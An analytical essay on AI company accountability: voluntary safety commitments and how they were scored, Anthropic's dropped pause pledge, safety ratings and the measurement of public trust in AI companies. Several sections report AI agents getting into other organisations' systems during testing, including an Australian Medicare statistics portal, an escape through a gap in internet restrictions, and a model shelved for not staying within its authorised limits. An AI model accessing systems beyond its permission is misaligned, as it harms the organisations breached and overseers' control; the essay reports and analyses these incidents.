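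The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Both offered several ways to report a concern, but even the leading companies scored at or near zero on some aspects of handling reports, such as standards for investigating them. Meta's policy got reasonable marks for quality, yet the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Institute collected the evidence before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

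### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. For example, they divided the promise to research risks to society into four parts, one of which was to "protect children". They then searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator if the documents were enough evidence that it had met it.

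Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The table gives the percentage of points each company received overall and on three of the commitments.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Protecting models from theft | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 100 | 67 | 71 |
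| Anthropic | 80 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Google | 77 | 67 | 33 | 86 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 33 | 67 | 71 |
| Amazon | 67 | 33 | 33 | 86 |
| Meta | 67 | 67 | 0 | 71 |
| IBM | 53 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Nvidia | 50 | 67 | 0 | 86 |
| Salesforce | 50 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Palantir | 47 | 0 | 100 | 43 |
| Cohere | 43 | 33 | 0 | 71 |
| Scale AI | 40 | 33 | 0 | 43 |
| Adobe | 37 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Inflection | 37 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
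| Stability AI | 37 | 33 | 0 | 57 |
| Apple | 13 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The researchers were satisfied only with OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. No company received the point for helping citizens understand what AI can do and how it affects them.

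The paper reports some scores inconsistently. Its text lists Palantir and Scale AI at 37% each, but the published average of 53% fits the higher figures in its tables, which appear above. The average for protecting models is 17% in one place and 23% in another, a gap that matches the difference between giving Palantir no marks and full marks on that commitment. These inconsistencies don't affect the companies at the top.

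A more serious weakness is that the scores measure what companies have published. A developer with perfect security would score zero for it if it published nothing about its methods, and it might have good reason not to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some points were also very easy to earn. The average score for marking AI-generated pictures and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made neither received full marks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

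The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, since a company with a good red team in 2024 may have had one before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report on their progress after a period such as six months. These changes would provide the visibility that the 2023 promises lacked, but no penalty for breaking a promise.

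A promise with a specific deadline is easier to judge. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google was significantly late in publishing the documents on its Gemini 2.5 model, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing them. The lawmakers could do this because anyone could see that Google had released the model without the documents.

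### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain the industry's best-known promise, which was to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge. Anthropic would now consider a pause only under certain conditions, including a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards, and to let outsiders review some of the reports.

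Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Scher and colleagues partly accept the same argument about competition between countries. It is equally strong for companies, since a pause by one company out of five might gain very little time.

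But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable because it would apply even when stopping would hurt the company. One reviewer for the Safety Index judged that Anthropic's retreat in 2026 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges, in some cases because competitors might not keep to the same standard. If every company will stop only when the others do, none of them has promised to stop first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

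Anthropic was honest in announcing the change openly instead of keeping a pledge on paper that it no longer meant to honour. The change is still a reason to give less weight to its other policies, since the company can rewrite any of them by the same procedure. The old pledge was highly visible, but breaking it carried no penalty and nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it.

### Pauses and a shelved model

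Six months later, both leading companies did stop some of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, after the escape through a gap in its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would also pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. At the end of the month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

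These decisions are better evidence than a promise, because the companies lost time and probably money while competitors kept working. But a company that cared only about profit might also have shelved a model that ignores its limits, because such a model is hard to sell and could expose its developer to lawsuits. The hypothetical developer whose model made it easier to defraud pensioners would face a harder test, because the people harmed would never complain to the company.

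The pauses were also short, or covered only part of the companies' work, and the companies decided when to end them. OpenAI said it would resume its suspended training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but outsiders could not check whether that confidence was justified. Anthropic's old pledge would have differed in this because it tied a pause to a standard published in advance.

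### Who disclosed what, and how fast

Most of the pauses came after AI agents reached other people's computer systems while companies were testing or training them. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack that METR later investigated. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It reported a fourth case in September, and OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in the middle of that month.

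The Australian case is the best documented, because the government had to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except the last, which comes from KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

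| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
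| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

(Albanese at first gave the date of the breach as 18 July, but the released documents put it a month earlier.)

The 83-day delay before OpenAI's email had two parts, which reflect on different qualities. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. That is a failure of ability, since people would rely on a developer of superintelligence to keep track of its own agents. For at least the next 29 days, it knew and did not tell the government. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. But OpenAI could have warned the agency that its portal had a weakness and sent the details later.

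OpenAI made things worse by sending its notice to an address for tips from the public, where the email sat for almost 36 hours. KBIA reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The government was also slow, since the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days after the email. An official at the agency planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. So the public waited another two weeks after the government received the news, and OpenAI was not solely to blame for that delay.

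OpenAI still deserves some credit for finding and disclosing the intrusion. Australia's security agencies had not noticed it, and the company found it only by reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs. If OpenAI had said nothing, the public might never have known. A developer with no reported incidents may be more careful than OpenAI, or it may not have looked. Rating companies by their number of reported incidents would therefore reward them for not searching. Once an incident is known, how quickly and fully the company disclosed it is a fairer measure.

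In September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents. According to an email among the Australian documents, the time limits are six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. If the longer limit had started on 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, thirteen days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the company judges when an incident is ready, so it could meet every deadline and still be slow to disclose incidents.

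### What the company ratings measure

Few people have time to follow all this, so several organisations offer to do it for them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, publishes its Safety Index about twice a year. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and send the companies a survey. Five of the nine companies answered it for the July 2026 edition. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the domains they know, weighting each indicator as they see fit. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, with an A worth 4.

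| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
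| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The reviewers found no credible plan at any company for "existential safety", which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. OpenAI's grade had fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F since the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December.

The domain on current harms comes closest to measuring conduct. It includes outside researchers' tests of the companies' models and the companies' responses to serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba did better in this domain than Meta, even though Meta has published a safety framework and they have not. Much of the remaining evidence comes from public documents, and the Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades do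 not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. The evidence stops at 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Medicare breach, the Hugging Face attack or the pauses that followed.

Companies get credit on two of the ten information-sharing indicators for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing its Statement. Someone who thinks the Statement is mistaken would not hold a refusal to sign against a company. The effect on the grades is probably small, since these two indicators would make up about 3% of the overall score if the reviewers weighted all ten equally.

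*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) measures disclosure. Researchers, mostly at Stanford University, score 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering matters such as training data, access to models and monitoring after release. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Anthropic was among the companies that did not submit one.

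IBM came first with 95 out of 100 and Writer second with 72, according to Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index*. Of the six companies scored every year since 2023, Meta and OpenAI have fallen from the top two places to the bottom two. The researchers made several indicators harder in 2025, which may explain part of any fall in a company's score. It does not explain why Meta and OpenAI fell behind the others, because all six were scored on the same indicators. Stanford HAI attributes the shifts to real changes in practice, such as Meta publishing no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

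A company can score high on transparency and still show little evidence of safety work. IBM, for example, had received no points for red-teaming in the White House study, which used documents from a year earlier. OpenAI came first in that study but near the bottom of the long-running group in the Transparency Index. It had published evidence of keeping many of its promises to the White House, but those promises did not include disclosing much about its training data.

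In August 2026 Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates large American companies, reviewed what 1,002 companies disclosed in nine areas, such as board oversight of AI, data protection and retraining for employees. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 498 of them disclosed nothing in any area. About a quarter disclosed that their board oversees AI, and for 119 companies this was the only disclosure. Only 10% had a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation.

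Most of these companies use AI but do not build it, so the averages are weak evidence about frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were in the sample, but only Salesforce disclosed in all nine areas. This rating measures documentation more purely than the other two do, and it cannot distinguish a board that questions its engineers every month from one that has only added "AI" to a committee's terms of reference.

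It also matters who funds the ratings. The Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. It does not depend on the companies it grades, though it campaigns against some of their plans. Elon Musk was an early donor, but his company xAI still received an F. Stanford's AI institute, which houses the Transparency Index, accepts money from companies through an affiliate programme. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scores, and that a colleague independently reviewed his work. Klyman also co-wrote the White House study, which used the same method.

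Just Capital promotes a product in the announcement of its findings that lets companies compare their disclosures with their peers'. The product gives it a reason to make disclosure seem important, whether or not disclosure makes anyone safer. News organisations can have similar ties to the companies they cover. NPR ended its report on Anthropic's first day of trading by telling listeners that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.

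## How surveys measure trust in AI companies

Surveys ask whether people are willing to depend on an AI developer, while company ratings grade what it publishes and how it behaves. Survey questions about trust measure different things. Some ask whether people are confident that companies will handle AI responsibly. Others ask whether people would let companies make the decisions, or whether they think well of a particular brand. One person could sincerely say that she expects Google to do right by its customers, has only some confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and strongly objects to letting them decide how far the technology should go.

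Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, published one of the first large American surveys on trust in AI companies in January 2019. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that they interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a sample of 2,000 that reflected the country's mix of gender, age, race, education, religion and politics. They asked how much confidence people had in fifteen organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Each person rated five of these, chosen at random, so only 674 rated "tech companies". Of these 674, 10% had a great deal of confidence, 34% a fair amount, 28% not too much and 15% none, and 12% did not know.

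Zhang and Dafoe also asked how much confidence people had in organisations to "manage the development and use of AI", using the same answer options. About 42% had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies, compared with 27% for the federal government. A later conference paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), describes trust in all these institutions as low to moderate.

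Their results are hard to compare with recent ones, because the companies and the technology have changed. Before answering, respondents read examples of what AI could do, from a list that included blocking spam and recommending films. OpenAI appeared only as an example of a non-profit research organisation, with a note that it "seeks to develop safe AI". About 40% had confidence in such an organisation, but they were not rating the company that OpenAI has since become.

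### Where to draw the line

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. It asked how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and how much they had in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively. Pew randomised the order of the two questions and listed the answers from best to worst for some people and from worst to best for others, so that order would not bias the totals. The table gives percentages, with those from August 2024 for comparison.

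| Answer | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Quite a bit | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Some | 24 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Not too much | 39 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| None | 20 | 21 | 21 | 26 |
| Not sure | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

A journalist could truthfully write that 8% of Americans have at least quite a bit of confidence in the companies, that 33% have at least some, or that 59% have little or none. The only difference between the 8% and the 33% is whether people who answered "some" are counted, and it isn't obvious what those people meant. Somebody with some confidence in a surgeon may well look for another one, though the same level of confidence in a weather forecast is probably enough to go for a walk. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) charts the people with "not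 too much" or no confidence, which emphasizes the 59%.

All three figures are correct, but each suits a different argument. A developer that needed only the absence of firm distrust could cite the 41% who did not choose either of the two lowest answers. If it needed people to be confident enough to accept a grave risk, the 8% would be more relevant. Even the 33% is far below the 60% used earlier as an illustrative threshold for public buy-in, though Pew did not ask whether people approved of building superintelligence.

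The scale also affects comparisons between surveys. Zhang and Dafoe offered no middle answer, so a person with moderate confidence had to choose between "a fair amount" and "not too much". In Pew's survey the same person could choose "some". Comparing the 44% who were at least fairly confident in tech companies in the earlier survey with Pew's 8% or 33% therefore does not show that trust collapsed.

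Pew asked the same question in two surveys eighteen months apart, and confidence in companies hardly changed. The share answering "not sure" about companies fell by two points, and no other answer about them changed by more than one point. Over the same period, the share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44%. Greater familiarity seems to have made little difference to overall confidence in companies, although it could have raised some people's confidence and lowered others'.

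Survey totals can stay steady while individual people's answers change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 people whom the centre interviewed twice, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 42% to 39%, well within chance variation. But the correlation between each person's two answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Some people had changed their minds in opposite directions, or had no firm view and answered differently the second time. Annenberg did not ask about trust in companies, but there is little reason to think people's views on that are more settled.

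### What the margin of error covers

Pew reports a margin of sampling error of ±1.6 percentage points. The calculation starts with simple random sampling, in which every adult has the same chance of selection. If a proportion *p* of *n* respondents give an answer, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error for an answer that half of 5,119 people give is 1.96 × √(0.25/5,119), or about 1.4 points. If pollsters drew many such samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.4 points of the true figure for the population. The margin is widest for answers near 50%, and is about 0.7 points for the 8% with high confidence in companies.

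Pew's margin is wider than 1.4 because its sample is more complicated. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the respondents belong to a panel that Pew recruits at random. This makes it a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known but not necessarily equal chance of selection. Pew sampled extra people from some groups and gave their answers less weight. Pollsters also give more weight to groups that are less likely to respond. Weighting makes the sample resemble the country, but because some people's answers then count more than others', the results vary more by chance.

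Annenberg reports how much weighting widens the margin of error in its survey of 1,320 adults, from the 2.7 points that simple random sampling would give to about 3.5. Its sample is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. By the same reasoning, Pew's sample of 5,119 is equivalent to a simple random sample of roughly 3,750.

The margin of error is wider for smaller groups within the sample. Good Morning America (2026) gives ±2.2 points for the 2,605 people in Pew's survey who use chatbots. The margin for a change between two surveys is also wider than the margin for either survey alone. If Pew's 2024 survey was about as precise as its 2026 survey, the margin for a change in a figure near 50% would be about 2.3 points. The one-point changes in confidence in companies could therefore easily be due to chance, but the five-point rise in the share of people with no confidence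 in the government probably was not.

None of these margins accounts for people who never took part. In February 2026, 87% of the panel members whom Pew invited completed the survey, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. Weighting can correct for a shortage of young men, but it can correct for a shortage of suspicious people only if suspicion correlates with age, education or another characteristic that the pollster measures. Suppose 65% of adults had little or no confidence in companies but were a fifth less likely than everyone else to take part. The survey would then show about 60%. That error is three times Pew's margin, and interviewing more people in the same way would not reduce it.

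The margin of error also does not account for the effects of wording. Pew asks about "U.S. companies", which could include banks and supermarkets as well as frontier developers, and it combines developing AI and using it in a single question. A respondent who is happy for his bank to detect fraud with AI but alarmed by what OpenAI is training has to give one answer covering both, and even surveying every adult in the country would not show how he weighed them.

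### Trust in businesses, brands and AI itself

Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans each year how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% now answer "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen for two years before the drop and is still somewhat above its 2023 and 2024 levels. It fell more among people aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%, and the share of that group with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

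A fall from 31% to 27% would be just large enough to be statistically significant in two simple random samples of about 1,000 people each, and weighted samples would have to be larger to show the same. Even a precise result would be only indirect evidence about AI developers, because most businesses that use AI, such as a supermarket predicting bread sales, do not build it. Gallup's figure is close to the 33% of people in Pew's survey who had at least some confidence in companies, but the two questions covered different conduct and had different answer options.

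The polling company Morning Consult asks about AI companies by name and as a group. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses Morning Consult's survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026 to measure "net trust", the percentage who say that a person or institution can be trusted to use AI responsibly minus the percentage who say that it cannot. AI companies scored −14, above large tech companies (−18) and the federal government (−28) but below banks (−7). The only positive scores were for respondents themselves (+16), their family (+7) and their friends (+5).

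Morning Consult's continuous brand tracking gives a more favourable result. It asks people whether they trust each of thousands of brands "to do the right thing", which is a question about general reputation. Ten AI brands had an average net trust of +8.5 in April 2026. (Another chart in the report gives +11.7 for March and April together.) AI companies score negatively on the responsible-use question and positively on this one, but both results could be right, because a person may expect Microsoft to honour a refund without expecting it to use AI responsibly.

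Much of the public has no opinion of these brands. In Laughlin's averages for nine of them, 25% of people express trust, 17% express distrust, and 58% say they don't know or have no opinion. An advertiser could leave out the undecided and claim that 60% of people with an opinion trust AI brands, while a critic could cite Laughlin's ranking of AI as tenth for distrust among 198 brand categories, between hard seltzers and social media. Both figures come from the same survey question, but the ranking is based only on distrust among people who know the brands. Morning Consult sells this tracking to companies, so it has an interest in persuading them that their reputations need watching.

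Polls about trust in AI itself also cause confusion. In a mid-February poll by YouGov (2026), 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal, and 58% trusted it not much or not at all. Morning Consult found in May that 15% trusted AI a lot, 22% some, 27% a little and 36% not at all. In the heading for this result, Laughlin wrote that nearly two-thirds of Americans "distrust AI", which counts everybody who trusted it a little. People can also distrust AI but trust its makers. For example, someone may think chatbots make too many mistakes to rely on but believe their developers are honest about the problem.

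Laughlin's report comes closer than the other surveys to separating the qualities that make a developer trustworthy. Only 13% of people agreed that AI companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks, which concerns integrity. The same proportion agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit harm, which is closer to benevolence. People who did not agree with a favourable statement did not necessarily disagree with it. For example, 12% said the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy and 28% said that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

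### Anthropic's Public Record

The largest of these surveys comes from an AI developer. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, in the first of a planned series called Anthropic Public Record. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

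| Institution | Trust it to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The survey also asked about hopes for AI, and curing diseases was the most popular, with 48% placing it among their top three. Job loss was the most common fear (64%), followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). The percentages for fears depend on Anthropic's threshold, which counted anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale of worry. Some 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. People can evidently want an institution involved without trusting it to decide, perhaps because they trust the alternatives even less.

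YouGov drew the respondents from its online panel. Unlike Pew, which recruits its panel at random, YouGov invites visitors to its website to join and offers to pay them. It set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity within each state, and Anthropic weighted the results to match the population. Volunteers may still differ from other people of the same age and education, for example by being more comfortable with technology. People without internet access could not take part.

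Anthropic reports a national margin of ±0.6 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 0.4. Anthropic's is wider because it aimed for roughly 1,000 people in most states regardless of population, so respondents in small states count for much less in the national result than those in large ones. This design lets Anthropic report separate results for every state, although some are imprecise because the samples are small, such as Alaska's 232 respondents. The national margin is much smaller than Pew's, but it covers only error due to chance. If people who join online panels are unusually trusting, the survey will overstate public trust even with 50,000 respondents.

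Anthropic sponsored the survey and had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, which makes the 15% more believable. But it chose the questions and which results to announce, and its announcement links the findings to its own policy proposals, including compulsory independent testing. A finding that people prefer independent experts to AI companies supports that proposal. Anthropic also paraphrases the trust question in the announcement, even though a small change in wording could change the result.

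### Why the rankings disagree

AI companies score 14 points above the federal government on trust in Morning Consult's survey but five points below it in Anthropic's. The table shows how these surveys differ from each other and from the earlier ones.

| Survey | Question | Answers | Sample | Result for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | Confidence in tech companies "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" | Four levels, or don't know | 674 of 2,000 adults, matched to the population | 44% a great deal or a fair amount |
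| Pew Research Center | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Five levels, or not sure | 5,119 adults, probability sample | 8% high, 25% some, 59% low |
| Gallup | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | From "a lot" to none at all | US adults, 2026 | 27% a lot or some |
| Laughlin, responsible use | Whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly | Trust minus distrust | 1,048 adults, 6 May 2026 | −14 |
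| Laughlin, reputation | Trust in a brand "to do the right thing" | Four levels, or no opinion | 700–5,000 people a month for each brand | +8.5 on average |
| Anthropic | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about AI | Percentage who trust | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, volunteer panel | 15% |

The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-point gap in Anthropic's survey is far larger than its margin of error. Morning Consult's sample is much smaller, but in a simple random sample of its size (1,048 people), the margin of error on the difference between two net scores would be no more than about nine points if answers about the two institutions were unrelated. Weighting would widen that margin somewhat, and it would be narrower if people who distrust one institution tend to distrust the other.

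Differences between the samples don't explain much either. Morning Consult probably used methods similar to those in another of its surveys that month, which questioned 1,501 adults online and weighted them by gender, age, race, education and region, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). YouGov's approach was much the same. Morning Consult's online sample doesn't seem to have contained too many AI enthusiasts, who would favour the companies, since 49% of its respondents used chatbots in April, the same proportion as in Pew's random panel two months earlier. Anthropic's survey included 16- and 17-year-olds, but they are too small a part of the population to reverse a five-point gap.

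Pew's survey also suggests that timing was not the cause. It took place between the other two, and more respondents had confidence in companies than in the government (8% to 5% for high confidence, and 33% to 25% for at least some).

The choice of scale could reverse a ranking. Suppose 15% of people trust AI companies and 45% distrust them, while 20% trust the government and 65% distrust it. The government ranks higher by the percentage who trust each, but the companies rank higher on net trust (trust minus distrust), at −30 against −45, because more people have no opinion of them. Morning Consult publishes net scores and Anthropic publishes the percentage who trust, so their results could reflect much the same public opinion even where their rankings differ.

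But the surveys that covered both institutions and published every answer offer little support for this. In Pew's survey, companies scored higher than the government on both measures, and about as many people were unsure about companies as about the government. The same is true of Zhang and Dafoe's question about managing AI, where 13% did not know how they felt about tech companies and 13% did not know about the federal government. Many people had no opinion in Morning Consult's brand tracking, but it covers particular companies, not the industry as a whole.

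That leaves wording as the most likely explanation. Morning Consult asked who can be trusted to *use* AI responsibly. AI companies use AI every day, and many people may think the government would use it clumsily or for surveillance. Anthropic asked about making decisions on the development and use of AI. A company that makes those decisions is judging its own conduct, so someone who considers it a competent user may still want someone else to make them. Respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts far more than any other institution, as one would expect if they wanted a neutral judge.

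Zhang and Dafoe's survey is some evidence against this explanation. "Managing" the development and use of AI sounds a lot like making decisions about it, yet tech companies were 15 points ahead of the federal government. Changing the question from developing AI to managing it lowered confidence in tech companies only from 44% to 42%, although confidence in four of the five companies the survey named fell by three to six points. Opinion may have changed since then, and "tech companies" may have sounded more reassuring than "AI companies" does now. A pollster could settle the matter by asking each question to a random half of the same sample, with the same answer choices. If AI companies led the government in one half and trailed it in the other, the wording would be the cause.

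Comparing trust in a company with trust in the government is a poor way to measure trust in the company, because the result can change without the company doing anything. Good Morning America reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% between Pew's two surveys, possibly because a Republican had become president. Trust in both companies and the government is usually low. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which draws on about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, finds that people in the United States and Britain trust neither tech companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own.

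### Trust to build superintelligence

None of the trust questions above mentions superintelligence, and most respondents were probably thinking of something more familiar. Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, the systems behind most of the break-ins of 2026. If a respondent who has some confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly is thinking of a recipe chatbot, her answer shows very little about whether she would let one of those companies build superintelligence.

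A survey respondent might trust AI companies much less with superintelligence than with today's AI, or she might dislike how they use her data today and still think their engineers are the best people to build superintelligence. Polls on slowing or banning AI development sometimes describe more powerful systems, but they measure which policy people prefer. Someone could trust a developer completely and still support a ban because of what its competitors might do.

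The surveys also measure what people expect of AI companies more than whether they are willing to depend on them. A person can believe that a company will probably behave responsibly and still refuse to stake her life on it without outside checks. Of the questions here, Anthropic's comes closest to measuring the discretion in Baier's account of trust, because it is about who should decide. But it groups together all decisions about AI, from designing a homework assistant to launching a superintelligence.

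A more useful question would describe the system and a decision that outsiders could not easily check. For example, a pollster could say that a company plans to build AI that would greatly outperform people at almost everything, and ask how far respondents would trust the company to decide on its own when the system was safe enough to run. The pollster could also tell a random half of the sample that independent auditors with full access had confirmed the company's safety claims. Comparing the halves would show whether hearing about the audit affected trust. With 5,000 respondents and weighting similar to Pew's, a difference of more than about three points would be hard to attribute to chance. Many respondents would be considering such a system for the first time, though, and might answer differently after a week of hearing the arguments.

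## How trust differs by company, party and country

A company seeking permission to build superintelligence would do so under its own name, so its own reputation would matter more than the industry's. In May 2026, the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies, placed Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios (2026). But registered voters surveyed that same month gave Anthropic far more negative ratings than positive ones. Both results can be right because the polls surveyed different people.

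### What a company's rating measures

The Harris Poll, which produces the ranking, first asks people which of the hundred companies they know. Each person then rates two companies they are at least somewhat familiar with on six aspects of reputation. About 325 people rate each company, and people who have never heard of Anthropic don't affect its score. A Caltech survey found that men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to know of Anthropic, though both were about equally aware of the largest technology companies. People who know Anthropic well enough to rate it probably follow technology news or use its chatbot, Claude. Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* describes a similar pattern in YouGov's brand data, where Claude does well on accuracy although fewer people have heard of it.

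Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters, conducted by the polling firm co/efficient by text message and landline on 2–4 May. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft received more positive than negative ratings, by an average of 20 points, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI received more negative than positive ratings, by 20 to 42 points.

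These two groups do not match what is known about how the companies handle AI. Apple came last of sixteen companies when Wang and colleagues scored them on the White House promises, and Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, yet voters preferred Apple to Anthropic. Owning iPhones for fifteen years gives someone good reason to think well of the phones, but teaches them very little about how Apple tests an AI model.

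Popular brands lost most of their advantage when co/efficient asked voters specifically about AI. Some 54% chose Google as the company they trusted most for online search, but only 10% chose it for developing AI responsibly. Google still came first, because 59% chose none of the eight companies or were unsure. That 59% combines people who distrust all eight with people who don't know. Evidence of careful work might persuade undecided voters, but those who have already rejected the whole industry may not believe it. Each voter could name only one company, so the 10% may exclude some people who trusted Google and another company, such as Microsoft, equally.

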